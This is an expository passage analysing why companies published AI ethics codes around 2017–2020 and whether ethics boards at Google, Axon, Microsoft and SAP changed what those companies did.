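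After Canada launched the first national AI strategy in March 2017, many other governments followed. Schiff and colleagues describe a 2018 review that already covered 18 national and regional strategies, comparing what each contained on ethics, research, talent, the future of work, industrial strategy, data, inclusion and the use of AI in government. Ethics had become a normal part of national plans for economic growth. Jobin and colleagues count some of these plans, including French and Indian ones, as ethics guidelines.

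The OECD's AI principles, adopted in May 2019, were the first that governments agreed on internationally. All 36 member countries signed up, along with six others. The text has five principles:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- human-centred values and fairness
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

The OECD also makes five recommendations to governments, on research funding, digital infrastructure, supportive policy, skills and international cooperation. None of this is legally binding. In June 2019 the G20 adopted principles drawn from the OECD's, which extended their reach to China, India and Russia.

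The European Union gave companies a commercial reason to follow its model. Its institutions promoted "trustworthy AI" as something Europe could sell. American and Chinese companies had more consumer data and more money, but a hospital or bank that couldn't test an AI product itself might pay extra for one it trusted. Tieto (2018) announced in October that it was joining the European AI Alliance, a forum where companies and others could comment on the expert group's drafts. The announcement lists two aims for the forum, to help prepare the ethics guidelines and to ensure Europe's competitiveness in AI.

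Some consultants were already selling the same idea to individual companies. Taylor and Dencik quote a 2016 book by Gry Hasselbalch and Pernille Tranberg that calls data ethics a "new competitive advantage". That advantage shrinks as competitors publish codes too, and once most suppliers have one, a company without a code may have to explain why. Companies could therefore have adopted codes at first to stand out and later to keep up with competitors.

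The official texts came too late to explain the jump in company codes in 2018. The expert group's final guidelines and the OECD's principles both date from spring 2019. Drafts and meetings could have influenced companies earlier, but people from companies also took part in those meetings, so ideas travelled in both directions. Official models better explain later codes, such as BMW's.

### A simple model of adoption

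Imitation can make the number of new codes rise and then fall even if nobody loses interest. Suppose that N companies might publish a code and that A of them already have one. Each company with a code influences r others in a year, chosen at random. Some of those already have a code, and only the rest, a share of (N − A) / N, can respond by writing one. The number of new codes in a year is therefore

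r × A × (N − A) / N

If 10 of 100 companies have a code at the start and r = 1, then 1 × 10 × 90 / 100 = 9 more companies adopt one in the first year. Each later year's calculation uses the updated total, so the second year starts with 19 companies. The table rounds the results to whole codes.

| Year | Companies with a code at the start | New codes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 |
| 2 | 19 | 15 |
| 3 | 34 | 23 |
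| 4 | 57 | 25 |
| 5 | 81 | 15 |
| 6 | 97 | 3 |

At first there are few codes to copy, so few companies write one. In the middle years there are many codes to copy and many companies still without one, so most codes are written then. By the sixth year almost every company has a code, so new ones nearly stop, even though no company has withdrawn its code or stopped caring about ethics.

A peak like the real one can therefore occur without a loss of interest. But it doesn't show that companies copied each other, because independent decisions can produce the same numbers. Suppose the 90 companies without a code ignore one another, and bad news about AI gets worse every year. If the news prompts 10% of those still without a code to publish one in the first year, and 19%, 34%, 57%, 81% and 97% in the following years, the yearly totals are exactly those in the table.

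Imitation alone could produce a peak as early and as small as the real one only if copying stayed within a group of perhaps several dozen companies, which is a strong assumption. In the model, new codes peak when about half the companies have one, yet most companies that used AI never published a code. With 1,000 companies instead of 100, and everything else the same, the peak would come in the seventh year, with about 249 new codes. Copying could have stayed within a small group, since the known codes come mostly from large and prominent firms, which watch each other closely. Even so, the model predicts one smooth rise and fall, whereas company codes dipped in 2019 and partly recovered in 2020.

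### Objections to the imitation view

Imitation can't explain the first codes. When IBM published its principles in January 2017, it had hardly any corporate examples to follow. It could draw on the tenets of the Partnership on AI, but IBM had helped found that group a few months earlier, so the origin of those tenets also needs explaining. Something else must have started the process, possibly the scandals, staff protests or fear of law. Imitation could then have spread codes to companies that none of these had directly affected.

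Similar wording is also weaker evidence of copying than it looks. A bank that uses AI to assess loans and a telephone company that uses it to answer customers both have to worry about bias, errors and personal data, so they could easily arrive at the same headings without reading each other's codes. The codes could also draw on a common source. Schiff and colleagues summarise a study in which Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls found that four established principles of bioethics and one new principle, "explicability", covered all 47 principles from six prominent documents. Two codes that both promise to avoid harm may therefore have taken the idea from medical ethics rather than from each other.

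Unusual features are better evidence of copying, because a shared problem wouldn't lead separate writers to the same ones. One example is "explicability", where most people would write "explainability" or "transparency". The word appears in a 2018 framework from AI4People, a European group whose scientific committee Floridi chaired, and in the Commission's 2019 guidelines. Floridi helped write those guidelines as a member of the expert group, so it is clear how the word got from one text to the other. A researcher could look for similar traces in company codes, such as an odd phrase, an unusual order of principles or the same surprising omission.

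Companies that did borrow were also selective. Jobin and colleagues found that data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main advocates of audits as a way to make AI more transparent, while companies mostly suggested technical solutions. If companies had simply copied the official documents, more of them would have recommended audits. Floridi calls the extreme form of this selectiveness "ethics shopping", in which an organisation picks principles from the many available to justify what it already does. As the number of codes grew, it became easier to find one that required no change.

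## What dates, authors, wording and interviews say about the companies' motives

All four explanations could be partly true, but they lead to different expectations about the codes and the people who wrote them.

| Explanation | When codes appear | Who writes them | What they contain | What managers report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worries about industrial data | As companies start to sell data services to factories, from about 2015 | Machine builders and their software suppliers, above all in Germany | Limits on collecting data, customers' control of it, protection of secrets | Business customers asked about their data |
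| Scandals and staff protests | Within months of a scandal, so mostly after March 2018 | Consumer brands, companies in the news, employers of scarce AI staff | Answers to the harms in the news | Fear for the company's reputation and of losing staff |
| Holding off law | When legislators start to consider rules | Companies that a law would cost most, and their trade associations | Praise for self-regulation, warnings against early laws | Hopes of preventing or shaping a law |
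| Imitation | Slowly at first, then in a cluster after prominent examples | Followers of well-known companies, in many industries | The same headings and phrases | Competitors or customers already had a code |

A company could promise to avoid bias because of a scandal, a likely law or a competitor's code, so a match with one row of the table is weak evidence of its motive, and a clear mismatch is more informative.

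### When companies published

The calendar below shows eleven corporate codes, reports and ethics units, along with the scandals of March 2018.

| Date | Company | What it published or set up |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | IBM | Principles on transparency and trust |
| October 2017 | DeepMind | A research unit on ethics and society |
| January 2018 | Microsoft | *The Future Computed*, a short book on AI and its place in society |
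| February 2018 | KPMG | *Guardians of Trust*, a report on responsibility for data analysis |
| *March 2018* | | *Cambridge Analytica and Project Maven become public scandals* |
| May 2018 | Deutsche Telekom | AI guidelines |
| June 2018 | Google | AI principles |
| September 2018 | SAP | Guiding principles and an advisory panel |
| October 2018 | Tieto | AI ethics guidelines |
| November 2018 | Futurice | Principles for ethical AI |
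| December 2018 | Microsoft | Principles for face recognition |
| February 2020 | Bosch | AI code of ethics |

The scandals of March 2018 can't explain the first four entries or *The Ethics of Code*, five principles that the British business-software company Sage published in 2017, but earlier controversies might. DeepMind had already faced criticism over the health data of 1.6 million people when it set up its unit, and ProPublica had reported on racial bias in COMPAS eight months before IBM published its principles. The scandal explanation therefore works better if it covers two years of growing criticism rather than a single month.

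Even the codes published soon after March 2018 may have earlier origins. If Deutsche Telekom began its code after the Cambridge Analytica reports, it had about two months to consult its own units, talk to outside organisations and agree on nine guidelines. That is possible, since Google published its principles nine weeks after its staff's letter, but Google was under much more pressure to hurry.

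The dates fit about equally well with the explanation that companies wanted to hold off legislation. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which includes rules on automated decisions, began to apply in May 2018, the same month Deutsche Telekom published its guidelines. Bosch announced its code in February 2020, on the day the European Commission published its white paper on AI. But at almost any time after 2016, some government was considering rules for AI or data, so nearly any publication date would have fitted this explanation.

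The order in which companies published is broadly consistent with imitation, since a few famous companies went first and many others followed. De Laat's *Companies Committed to Responsible AI* (2021) points out that DeepMind issued AI principles long before its owner, Google. Sage fits the pattern less well, because it published early despite being much less prominent than IBM or Microsoft.

Larger collections don't settle the matter because they usually give only the year. AlgorithmWatch's inventory has 38 private-sector entries. Eleven have no date and 12 are from 2018, but the inventory doesn't show which of those 12 came before March. It also dates *The Future Computed* to 2019, a year too late.

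Publication dates show when companies finished writing their codes, but the motive matters most when they decide to start. Google's own accounts are consistent with both a start in 2017 and a decisive push in April 2018. For most other companies, no public record shows when the work began.

### Which companies wrote the codes

The table sorts the 38 private-sector entries in the AlgorithmWatch inventory by industry.

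| Industry | Entries | Issuers |
|---|---|---|
| Software, internet and IT services | 17 | Google (4), Microsoft (4), IBM (3), DeepMind, Kakao, Sage, SAP, Tieto, Unity |
| Telecommunications | 4 | Deutsche Telekom, Telefónica, Telia, Vodafone |
| Manufacturing | 4 | Intel, Philips, Sony, a group of car companies |
| Consulting | 3 | Accenture (2), PwC |
| Finance | 1 | OP |
| Joint bodies | 3 | Partnership on AI, a software trade association, a German working group |
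| Other | 6 | Includes The New York Times and Verivox, a price-comparison site |

Manufacturers wrote only about a tenth of the entries, and none of their four documents is mainly about factory data. The car companies proposed safety standards for automated driving, Philips wrote about healthcare, Intel made recommendations to governments, and Sony, which makes consumer electronics, published general AI ethics guidelines. This counts against the view that worries about industrial data drove the wave of ethics codes.

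De Laat's list shows the same pattern. He looked for companies that had committed to AI principles and built their own AI, and he found 24. They include makers of chips, phones and medical equipment, but no company whose main business is factory machinery. However, he searched only in English, and his list from early 2021 doesn't include Bosch or BMW, which had both published codes by then. Researchers may have overlooked or excluded some of the missing manufacturers.

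Germany provides another test, because Industry 4.0 began there. Corrêa and colleagues found 20 German documents, of which companies wrote six, or 30%. If companies had written the same share of German documents as of the whole sample, they would have written about five. In North America, companies wrote 24 of 69 documents, or 35%. The researchers could read German, so language doesn't explain why they found no surplus of German company documents. Six documents are too few to rule out a small effect, but a strong one should have been visible.

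The scandal explanation predicts the large share from software and internet companies, since these companies were in the news and competed for AI specialists. The law explanation predicts it too, because a strict AI law would have affected them most. If the main aim was to influence legislators, trade associations should also be prominent. AlgorithmWatch lists most of them separately from companies, and that list includes only five, among them Bitkom and the Information Technology Industry Council. This counts slightly against the law explanation, though an association can lobby without publishing a code.

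Consulting firms had a motive that none of the four explanations covers well. Accenture and PwC sell advice, and a framework for responsible AI advertises it. AlgorithmWatch classifies all three of their documents as "recommendations", along with 11 of the other 35 private-sector entries. In those documents, the companies were at least partly telling others what to do rather than making promises about themselves.

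The range of industries gives some support to the idea that companies imitated each other, since a newspaper, a bank and a video game software company had few problems in common. But when AlgorithmWatch first described its inventory, it found that only a few companies had developed their own frameworks. Coalitions and universities had written most of the others and then invited companies to sign. Counts of company codes would miss any company that followed the trend by signing someone else's text.

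### What the codes contain

*AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2021) is the most detailed comparison of company codes with other codes. It covers 112 documents from January 2016 to July 2019: 54 from public bodies, 26 from companies and 32 from non-governmental organisations, a group that included universities and professional societies. Two people read each document and scored it on 25 ethical topics, giving 0 if the topic was absent, 1 for a passing mention and 2 for a substantive discussion. In a short code, one clear sentence could earn a 2.

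| Measure | Companies | Public bodies | Non-governmental organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of topics, out of 25 | 12 | 16.6 | 15.5 |
| Average score per topic, from 0 to 2 | 0.76 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Documents that discuss how a specific law applies | about 1 in 5 | more than half | about 1 in 3 |
| Average length in pages | 14 | 39 | 46 |

Company documents covered clearly fewer topics than those of the other two groups, but in similar depth. The average score for topics that were present was roughly 1.5 to 1.6 in all three groups. Company documents were probably narrower partly because they were shorter. They covered almost three quarters as many topics as public bodies' documents in little more than a third of the pages.

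Company codes contain little law, as one would expect if companies wanted readers to see ethics as a substitute for law. Schiff and colleagues raise this possibility but also give a more innocent reason. Public bodies often wrote to prepare future regulation, while companies wrote mainly for customers and about complying with existing rules. A company telling customers about its values has little reason to analyse a statute.

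In *The Future Computed*, Microsoft wrote that AI "needs to continue to develop and mature" before anyone can write rules for it. Schiff and colleagues quote its forecast that this would take more than a couple of years but almost certainly less than two decades. This is direct evidence that a company used a document about AI ethics to argue for waiting to write rules. Microsoft published the document before the scandals of March 2018, so they can't have prompted it. Intel's 2017 paper asked governments to remove barriers to data access and encourage investment in research, but also to identify and reduce discrimination by AI.

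By early 2021, about 10 of the 24 companies that de Laat studied had publicly supported government regulation alongside self-regulation. Most of these companies wanted regulation to focus on high-risk uses, which they presented as a sensible middle course between no rules and outright bans. Their position fits an attempt to shape the law better than an attempt to prevent it.

How companies' AI principles deal with data is a good test of the industrial explanation. All 19 companies in de Laat's sample that had their own AI principles mentioned fairness or bias, 18 mentioned transparency and 17 mentioned safety or security, but only 13 mentioned privacy. If companies had mainly been answering complaints about collecting too much data, privacy should have been near the top. IBM and Salesforce, which sell software and services to other businesses, did promise clients control of their data. That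 promise is close to what a factory owner would want, but only these two of the 19 companies made it, and neither is a machine builder.

The same figures do not fit part of the scandal explanation well. Cambridge Analytica was a privacy scandal, so codes written in response to it should have stressed privacy. The codes' attention to bias fits the reports on COMPAS and face recognition much better. Misinformation was also in the news after the 2016 US election, yet Schiff and colleagues found it among the least discussed topics in their whole collection. Companies may have thought it had little to do with AI. They may also have preferred to leave out a subject on which social networks could be criticized.

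In Corrêa and colleagues' sample, companies mentioned reliability more often than any other principle, in a category that also includes safety, security and trustworthiness. It appears in 87.5% of company documents and 78% of all documents, which implies about 75% of non-company documents. Governments most often mentioned transparency, and campaign groups most often mentioned fairness. Business customers care about reliability, so this gives some support to Tan and Hoffmann's claim that companies wanted customers to trust new systems. But carmakers, hospitals and people buying phones all want reliable products, whether or not they are worried about factory data.

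The similarity of the companies' lists gives some support to the idea that they imitated one another. Of the 19 companies in de Laat's table, 16 covered four or five of his five main principles, and the other three covered three. He warns that the shared words leave a lot of room for interpretation. Transparency, for example, can mean explaining how a system works in general, which factors affected one decision, or what would have led to a different result. A company could therefore have copied another's heading without making the same commitment. Early drafts would help to distinguish copying from coincidence, particularly if they contained passages from other companies' codes.

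### The reasons companies may have had

Schiff, Biddle and colleagues (2020), in *What’s Next for AI Ethics, Policy, and Governance?*, proposed six motives for writing an AI ethics document. They grouped the motives in three pairs, which they later refined:

- **Goals:** to benefit society or reduce harm, and to gain an economic or political advantage.
- **Strategies:** to guide change inside the organisation, and to influence its surroundings, including the law.
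- **Signals:** to look socially responsible, and to look like a leader in AI.

An organisation can have several of these motives at once. It can also want to look responsible and actually be responsible. A company that has spent money on safer products, for example, has good reason to want people to know about it.

The list is useful because the four explanations partly answer different questions. A scandal may prompt a company to act, while holding off a law is a goal. Imitation may explain why the company chose to publish principles rather than hire more testers. Three of the explanations could therefore apply to the same company if it reacted to a scandal by copying a competitor's code in the hope of avoiding a law.

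Schiff and colleagues argue that some documents, including SAP's principles, are hard to explain without real concern for society. In its principles, SAP says it wants to help the world run better and improve people's lives. This is weak evidence of SAP's motives, because a company with purely commercial motives would have written much the same sentence. The researchers acknowledge that stated motives may differ from actual ones, that divisions of one company may disagree, and that they had no systematic method for inferring motives from the documents.

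### What managers said in interviews and a survey

Between 2017 and 2019, researchers interviewed and surveyed dozens of people who managed data ethics at companies or advised companies on it. The research focused on the United States and covered policies for managing the risks of advanced data analysis and AI. A company might never publish such policies, so the research is only indirect evidence about ethics codes. But it dates from the peak years, before people could reinterpret their reasons in light of later events.

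The managers gave six main reasons for their work. They wanted to protect their company's reputation, prepare for or influence future law, keep employees, make decisions faster, gain an advantage over competitors, and act on the values of the company or its chief executive.

Reputation was among the reasons interviewees mentioned most, and they still had the recent Cambridge Analytica scandal in mind. Several also said that data scientists were scarce and could easily change jobs. One said that young engineers arrived from university with strong views on privacy and civil liberties, and that a company without the best engineers wouldn't have the best product. These answers support the explanation that scandals and protests led companies to adopt ethics codes, including companies that had no scandal of their own.

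A less obvious motive was the wish for faster decisions. Companies with no agreed way to judge a risky project often did nothing, because cautious colleagues could always block it. One adviser said such companies used only 30% or 40% of their data, or of its value. Rules allowed them to approve more projects, so ethics work could help a company use more data even though it also ruled out some uses.

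The aims regarding law that came up in the interviews were the same three that distinguish companies' lobbying: to prevent rules, to shape them and to prepare for them. In the survey, almost 70% of respondents expected new US state rules on data analysis within five years, and almost half expected federal ones. This makes it plausible that companies acted with future law in mind. However, the published quotations about all three aims come from one adviser who worked with many companies, so the detailed testimony is limited. The adviser also said that many organisations didn't want to invest in anything until they had to.

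The survey also compared which companies had a policy for managing the risks of "big data".

| Group | Share with a policy | Comparison group | Share with a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies selling mainly to consumers | 86% | Companies selling mainly to businesses | 57% |
| Industry had faced media pressure | 77% | Industry had not | 40% |
| Industry had faced pressure from advocacy groups | 75% | Industry had not | 50% |
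| Industry had faced pressure from employees or investors | 80% | Industry had not | 58% |

All four differences are in the direction the scandal explanation predicts. The first is also the opposite of what one would expect if business customers' worries about data had been the main cause. But none is statistically significant, so each could be due to chance. The survey also can't show that pressure came before the policies. About half of the respondents said media pressure on their industry began between 2015 and 2019, and almost three quarters of their companies adopted policies between 2016 and 2019, so the two grew at about the same time.

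The interviews give some support to the explanation based on industrial data. One manager said that consumers rarely read privacy policies, but a company about to sign a software contract worth millions of dollars reads every word. Suppliers to such customers must be able to show that they follow their own rules. Tan and Hoffmann make the same argument about a different industry, and it may apply to machine builders too.

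None of the six reasons was that competitors already had a policy. This is only weak evidence against imitation, because managers may copy without noticing and have little reason to admit it to a researcher. Surprisingly many managers mentioned wanting a competitive advantage, which suggests that some companies wanted to be different from their rivals.

Also, the people who answered worked in data ethics or sold advice about it, so they had reasons to believe the work was valuable and to describe it in terms their employers would accept. Other employees might have given different accounts. AlgorithmWatch describes a 2019 study by Ustek-Spilda and colleagues in which some developers of connected devices saw ethics as an obstacle to innovation, others as part of complying with rules, and others as a selling point.

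Investors are the only outside group whose requests researchers can match to particular companies, though only after the peak. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks companies, coordinates a coalition of investors that asks technology companies to adopt AI principles. The alliance's *Augmenting Ethical AI* (2023) reports that 52 of the 200 companies it assessed had published principles by September 2023, up from 33 in 2021. Coalition members had contacted all 19 companies that accounted for the increase. Its *2025 AI CIC Progress Report* (2025) reports that 19 of the 44 companies the coalition targeted from 2022 to 2024 published new principles in that period.

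This is better evidence than a general fear of bad publicity, because the coalition made a specific request and some companies then did what it asked. But 25 of the targeted companies didn't publish a code, and the coalition may have chosen companies that were already likely to. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 also gave technology companies a new reason to say something about AI. A similar list for 2018, showing who asked for a code and when, would be useful.

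### Why hidden motives are hard to prove

Critics who accuse companies of ethics washing are making a claim about motives, and they have mostly supported it with the codes themselves. Heymans and Heyman (2024) argue in *Identifying stakeholder motivations in normative AI governance* that such claims lack a robust research method for going beyond the documents, and they name Hagendorff's work as an example. A vague code may come from a company that wants to avoid commitments, a committee that couldn't agree, or an author in a hurry.

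Heymans and Heyman reviewed 27 studies to find better methods for studying motives. Many of the studies analysed texts or public statements, and few tried to uncover concealed intentions. They consider ethnography the most promising approach, in which a researcher spends a long time with a group, watches how its members make decisions and talks to them as they do it. They found only one study that had used ethnography specifically to uncover hidden agendas, and it was about an information system for mental health care. Ochigame's account of the MIT Media Lab's AI ethics group is the closest example in AI ethics, but the lab wasn't a company and he was a critic of the work he described.

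Their criticism applies equally to people who believe the companies meant well, because neither a generous nor a cynical reading of a code is evidence of what its authors intended. But the review covers research on policy in general, and Heymans and Heyman say the methods still need critical testing before anyone relies on them for AI policy.

Drafting records would be the best evidence of a company's motives. They would include the message that commissioned the code, the other codes its writers read, the successive drafts, and the comments of engineers, lawyers and lobbyists. If a company had begun a draft in 2017, the scandals of March 2018 could not have prompted it. If its lobbyists had removed a promise because a legislator might turn it into law, that would strongly support the law explanation. A note from the sales department about customers' machine data would support Tan and Hoffmann.

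Few outsiders have seen records of how companies wrote their codes. Schiff and colleagues found that about three quarters of company documents came from a single organisation or a small group, with no sign of wider participation. They recommend interviewing the people who wrote the documents. The published account of how Merck KGaA wrote its code is a rare exception, but that code dates from 2021, after the peak.

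## Whether codes and ethics boards changed what companies did

A company's motives for writing a code matter less if the code changes what it builds or sells. The evidence on whether codes and ethics boards do this is uneven. Boards are the best documented, because some members published reports, gave interviews or resigned in public. The evidence on codes alone consists of an experiment with developers, a few interview studies, and the history of Google's pledges on weapons and surveillance, which the company dropped in 2025.

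### Why companies set up ethics boards

Somebody has to interpret a principle like Google's promise to avoid surveillance that violates accepted norms, deciding which norms count and whether a particular product violates them. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023), a guide for AI companies, includes this among the jobs a board can do. A board can also advise the company's directors, review products before release, and give whistleblowers someone to contact.

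Companies also had more defensive reasons for creating ethics guidelines and committees. Taylor and Dencik found that these tended to appear when a company's reputation was suffering and new rules might limit its business. Facebook set up an ethics working group in 2016, after several cases in which it had used data in ways its users didn't expect. The Dutch bank ING announced a data ethics council after well-publicised mistakes in reusing customers' data.

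Palantir created its ethics board in 2012. Courtney Bowman, who helped run the company's internal privacy team, told Taylor and Dencik that most of the company's computer science recruits came from left-leaning universities, and that the ethics process helped it hire people who would otherwise have refused to talk to it. When they asked whether the board or his own team could veto a project, he replied, "I wouldn't characterise it as an explicit veto."

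### What gives a board power

A board's power depends mainly on who chooses its members, what they may see, whether they can publish, and whether they can stop a project.

A company that picks every member can change the board's direction over time, so Schuett and colleagues think a board is more independent if it appoints its own later members. They also argue that nobody should be able to remove a member over a decision. Employees know the company and whom to ask, but managers can disband a committee of employees whenever they like, and a member who opposes a profitable product may risk their career. Outsiders can speak more freely but have to rely on what the company shows them.

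A board could stop a project only if the company agreed by contract to obey it. The closest example is Meta's Oversight Board, which makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. Meta pays into a trust, which funds a separate company that hires the members for three-year terms. A committee of the board selects new members. But the board rules on what people post rather than on which products Meta should build. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept such an arrangement, because it would limit their freedom.

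The table compares four better-known boards of the period. Aether is short for "AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research".

| Board | Who chose the members | What they could see | What they could publish | Power to stop a project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's external council, 2019 | Google | Difficult cases that Google brought to them | General lessons; Google also planned a summary report | None |
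| Axon's ethics board, 2018 to 2022 | Axon at first; later members also needed the board's approval | Products in development, in confidence | Their own reports, and their views on products already announced | None |
| SAP's advisory panel, from 2018 | SAP | SAP's announcement didn't specify | SAP's announcement didn't specify | None |
| Microsoft's Aether committee | Microsoft | Internal projects, as employees | Advice went to Microsoft's leadership | None of its own |

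All four could only advise, so their influence depended on whether managers listened and on what members could do if managers didn't.

The freedom to publish helps a board, but it doesn't protect it from being closed. The outside panel at DeepMind Health, a Google-owned business that worked with British patient data, had unusual freedom. Its members signed no confidentiality agreements and could hire their own researchers. In 2018, when Google was absorbing DeepMind Health, the members said publicly that they worried about whether the business could keep Google's parent company from using the data for profit. By the end of the year the panel was gone, and Taylor and Dencik describe it as "possibly a victim of its own success."

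### Google's external council

On 26 March 2019, Google announced an external council of eight people to consider the hardest questions that its AI principles raised, such as face recognition and fairness. The members included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, the former diplomat William Burns, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. According to Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), the council would meet four times that year.

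Complaints about James began at once. Percy, Dragicevic and colleagues (2021), in *Accountability in AI*, attribute the objections to some members' military connections and positions on civil rights. The Register's *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council* (2019) reports that Acquisti declined his place after four days and that Google staff launched a petition the next day. By 1 April almost a thousand people had signed, including academics and others in the industry, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council* (2019). Nearly 2,500 employees eventually signed. On 4 April, nine days after the announcement, Google closed the council and said it would find "different ways of getting outside opinions".

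The council never met, so it changed nothing. In *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC*, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson (2019), a council member, recalls that it was going to spend its whole first meeting testing a face recognition policy that Google had written internally. The people she talked to at Google seemed "profoundly disturbed" by what the technology could do. If she read them correctly, they wanted serious criticism, though of a policy that already existed.

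Critics thought the board's design would have failed anyway. AI Business' *Google's AI Ethics Board Closes After One Week* quotes Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, who called membership "an unpaid, toothless position" and doubted that anyone could understand Google's work in four meetings. Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* (2019) quotes her proposal for a board that would publish specific recommendations, so that Google would have to say whether it had followed them and why.

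Making recommendations public would have helped Google's council more than holding extra meetings, because the company would have had to reject any unwanted advice openly. Axon's board held only two full meetings a year and still got a good deal done, because members had paid time, staff support and written answers from engineers between meetings.

Google kept its internal system for reviewing projects. A "responsible innovation team" made the first assessment, and the most difficult cases went to senior experts and a council of senior executives (9to5Google, 2019). Google's outside council would therefore have advised executives who still made the decisions. Employees had no formal role in this system, yet they forced Google to publish a weapons pledge in 2018 and to close the outside council in 2019.

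### Axon's ethics board

Axon makes Tasers and is the largest US producer of police body cameras. It set up an ethics board in April 2018 made up of outside experts, including lawyers, technologists and former police chiefs. In its *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019), the board was unusually open about how it worked.

Axon paid each member $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each full meeting, so a member who attended both meetings received $15,000. It also paid $20,000 towards the costs of the Policing Project, a centre at New York University that organised the board's work. Axon promised to consult the board before launching any product that raised ethical concerns, and to explain its algorithms and the data behind them. Members could send engineers detailed written questions, and they reported that Axon had never refused them information. However, presentations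 took up much of the first meetings, and in one case the board learned about a product only shortly before discussing it. Axon then began to send material in advance.

Members of Axon's ethics board signed confidentiality agreements that covered products in development. They could speak freely about a product once Axon had made it public, but had to keep quiet about any product Axon abandoned. Persuading a company to drop a bad idea early is probably the most useful thing a board can do, and the public would rarely hear of it. The known record may therefore understate the board's influence.

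Axon's ethics board gave its best-known advice in June 2019, when it concluded that face recognition was not yet reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. It said Axon should at least wait until the technology was far more accurate and worked equally well for people of every race and gender. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, accepted this and promised, in a statement quoted by Complex, that the company would not sell face matching on its body cameras "at this time".

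It's hard to tell how much the advice changed, but the board probably delayed a possible product. According to the board's own report, no Axon staff were then working on putting face matching into a product, so Axon gave up something it wasn't yet building. But some people were already discussing face recognition on body cameras, and Smith said that without the board Axon might have gone ahead before it understood what could go wrong.

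The promise was also weaker than what campaigners had asked for. In April 2018, about 40 civil rights groups had told the board in a letter that real-time face recognition on body cameras was unethical and that no safeguard could make it acceptable. The board left open whether it could ever be justified. Smith qualified the promise with "at this time", which left Axon free to decide when to end it.

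That moment came in December 2025, when police in Edmonton, Canada, became the first force to test Axon's face recognition cameras. Biometric Update's *Edmonton police first to test facial recognition body cams from Axon* reports that up to 50 officers would wear them for a month. Smith called the trial "early-stage field research" rather than a product launch, according to an Associated Press story in the Daily Herald. Barry Friedman, a former chair of the ethics board, objected that Axon was going ahead without enough public debate, testing or expert vetting. The 2019 promise had held for about six and a half years, a long time for a voluntary commitment, but the board that had asked for it no longer existed by 2025.

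In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), nine members listed other effects of the board. They wrote that Axon had withdrawn a new tool for collecting data from social media and had supported laws on licence plate readers. The withdrawn tool is the better evidence, since Axon had already developed it. These are the members' own claims, but they were resigning in anger and had little reason to flatter the company.

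The resignations were over a drone armed with a Taser. Axon had proposed a small trial in which police would use the drone only where it might save them from firing a gun. The board considered the idea for more than a year and voted 8 to 4 against it in spring 2022. Members knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also worked out what controls a trial would need. On 2 June, nine days after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Smith announced a much bigger plan to develop drones to station in schools and other public places, along with cameras that streamed live video. The board had never considered this use. Friedman later said that he had "begged" Smith not to announce the plan without consulting the board.

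Nine of the twelve members resigned on 6 June, and Axon halted the project. The company could ignore a private 8 to 4 vote, but not the departure of nine well-known experts within days of its announcement. However, members can use resignation to influence a company only once.

The pause didn't last. The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reports that by April 2023 Axon was again describing weapons on robots as a long-term opportunity. In July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots, though Axon said it had still not shipped any drone with a Taser. After the conflict with its fairly independent board, Axon had replaced it with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council that was easier to manage. An Axon executive led the council, which reviewed "a limited number of products per year". The council's website carried no public reports or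 operating principles, and the old board's reports had disappeared from Axon's website.

### Microsoft's Aether committee and SAP's panel

Microsoft's Aether committee had about 20 members and advised the company's leaders. Schuett and colleagues note that it regularly invited engineers to its working groups. Of the four boards, it is linked to the most direct commercial effect. In April 2018, Eric Horvitz, the head of Microsoft's research labs and a leading figure in the committee, said at Carnegie Mellon University that its advice had led Microsoft to give up significant sales. In other cases, he said, Microsoft had made the sale but limited how the customer could use the technology, for instance by ruling out face recognition.

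He named no customers and gave no amounts, so outsiders can't check the claim or estimate how much Microsoft lost. A year later the company's president, Brad Smith, gave an example. Microsoft had refused to supply face recognition to a California police agency that wanted to scan the face of everyone its officers stopped. Smith said the software would have misidentified women and minorities more often. He presented the refusal as the company's decision, so it isn't clear what part Aether played.

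Even so, the claim is plausible, because an internal committee can hear about a sale before anyone signs a contract. An outside panel that meets a few times a year is likely to hear about it afterwards, if at all. But only Microsoft can tell the public what its committee achieved, and it has an incentive to pick the flattering cases.

SAP's panel is the hardest to judge because it has produced nothing like Axon's public reports or resignations. There is no good evidence on whether it changed a product. SAP announced the panel in September 2018, naming five outside members to advise on its AI principles together with an internal steering committee. They included a theologian, a privacy scholar and Henning Kagermann, a former SAP chief executive who knew the business well but wasn't much of an outsider.

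### What experiments and interviews show about codes

Most codes have no board behind them and depend on employees reading the text and acting on it. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether this happens with the code of the ACM, a large professional society for computing that updated its code that year. The researchers gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven short descriptions of ethical problems at work and asked what they would do. They told some participants to consider the ACM code when answering, and observed no effect compared with a control group.

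The result is evidence against the idea that a code works simply because people have read it, but it doesn't rule out a small effect. If the 168 participants were split evenly, a comparison on a single yes-or-no question would reliably detect only gaps of about 20 percentage points or more. The experiment also tested a professional society's code in hypothetical situations. An employer's code may matter more if managers refer to it when they approve projects or consider promotions.

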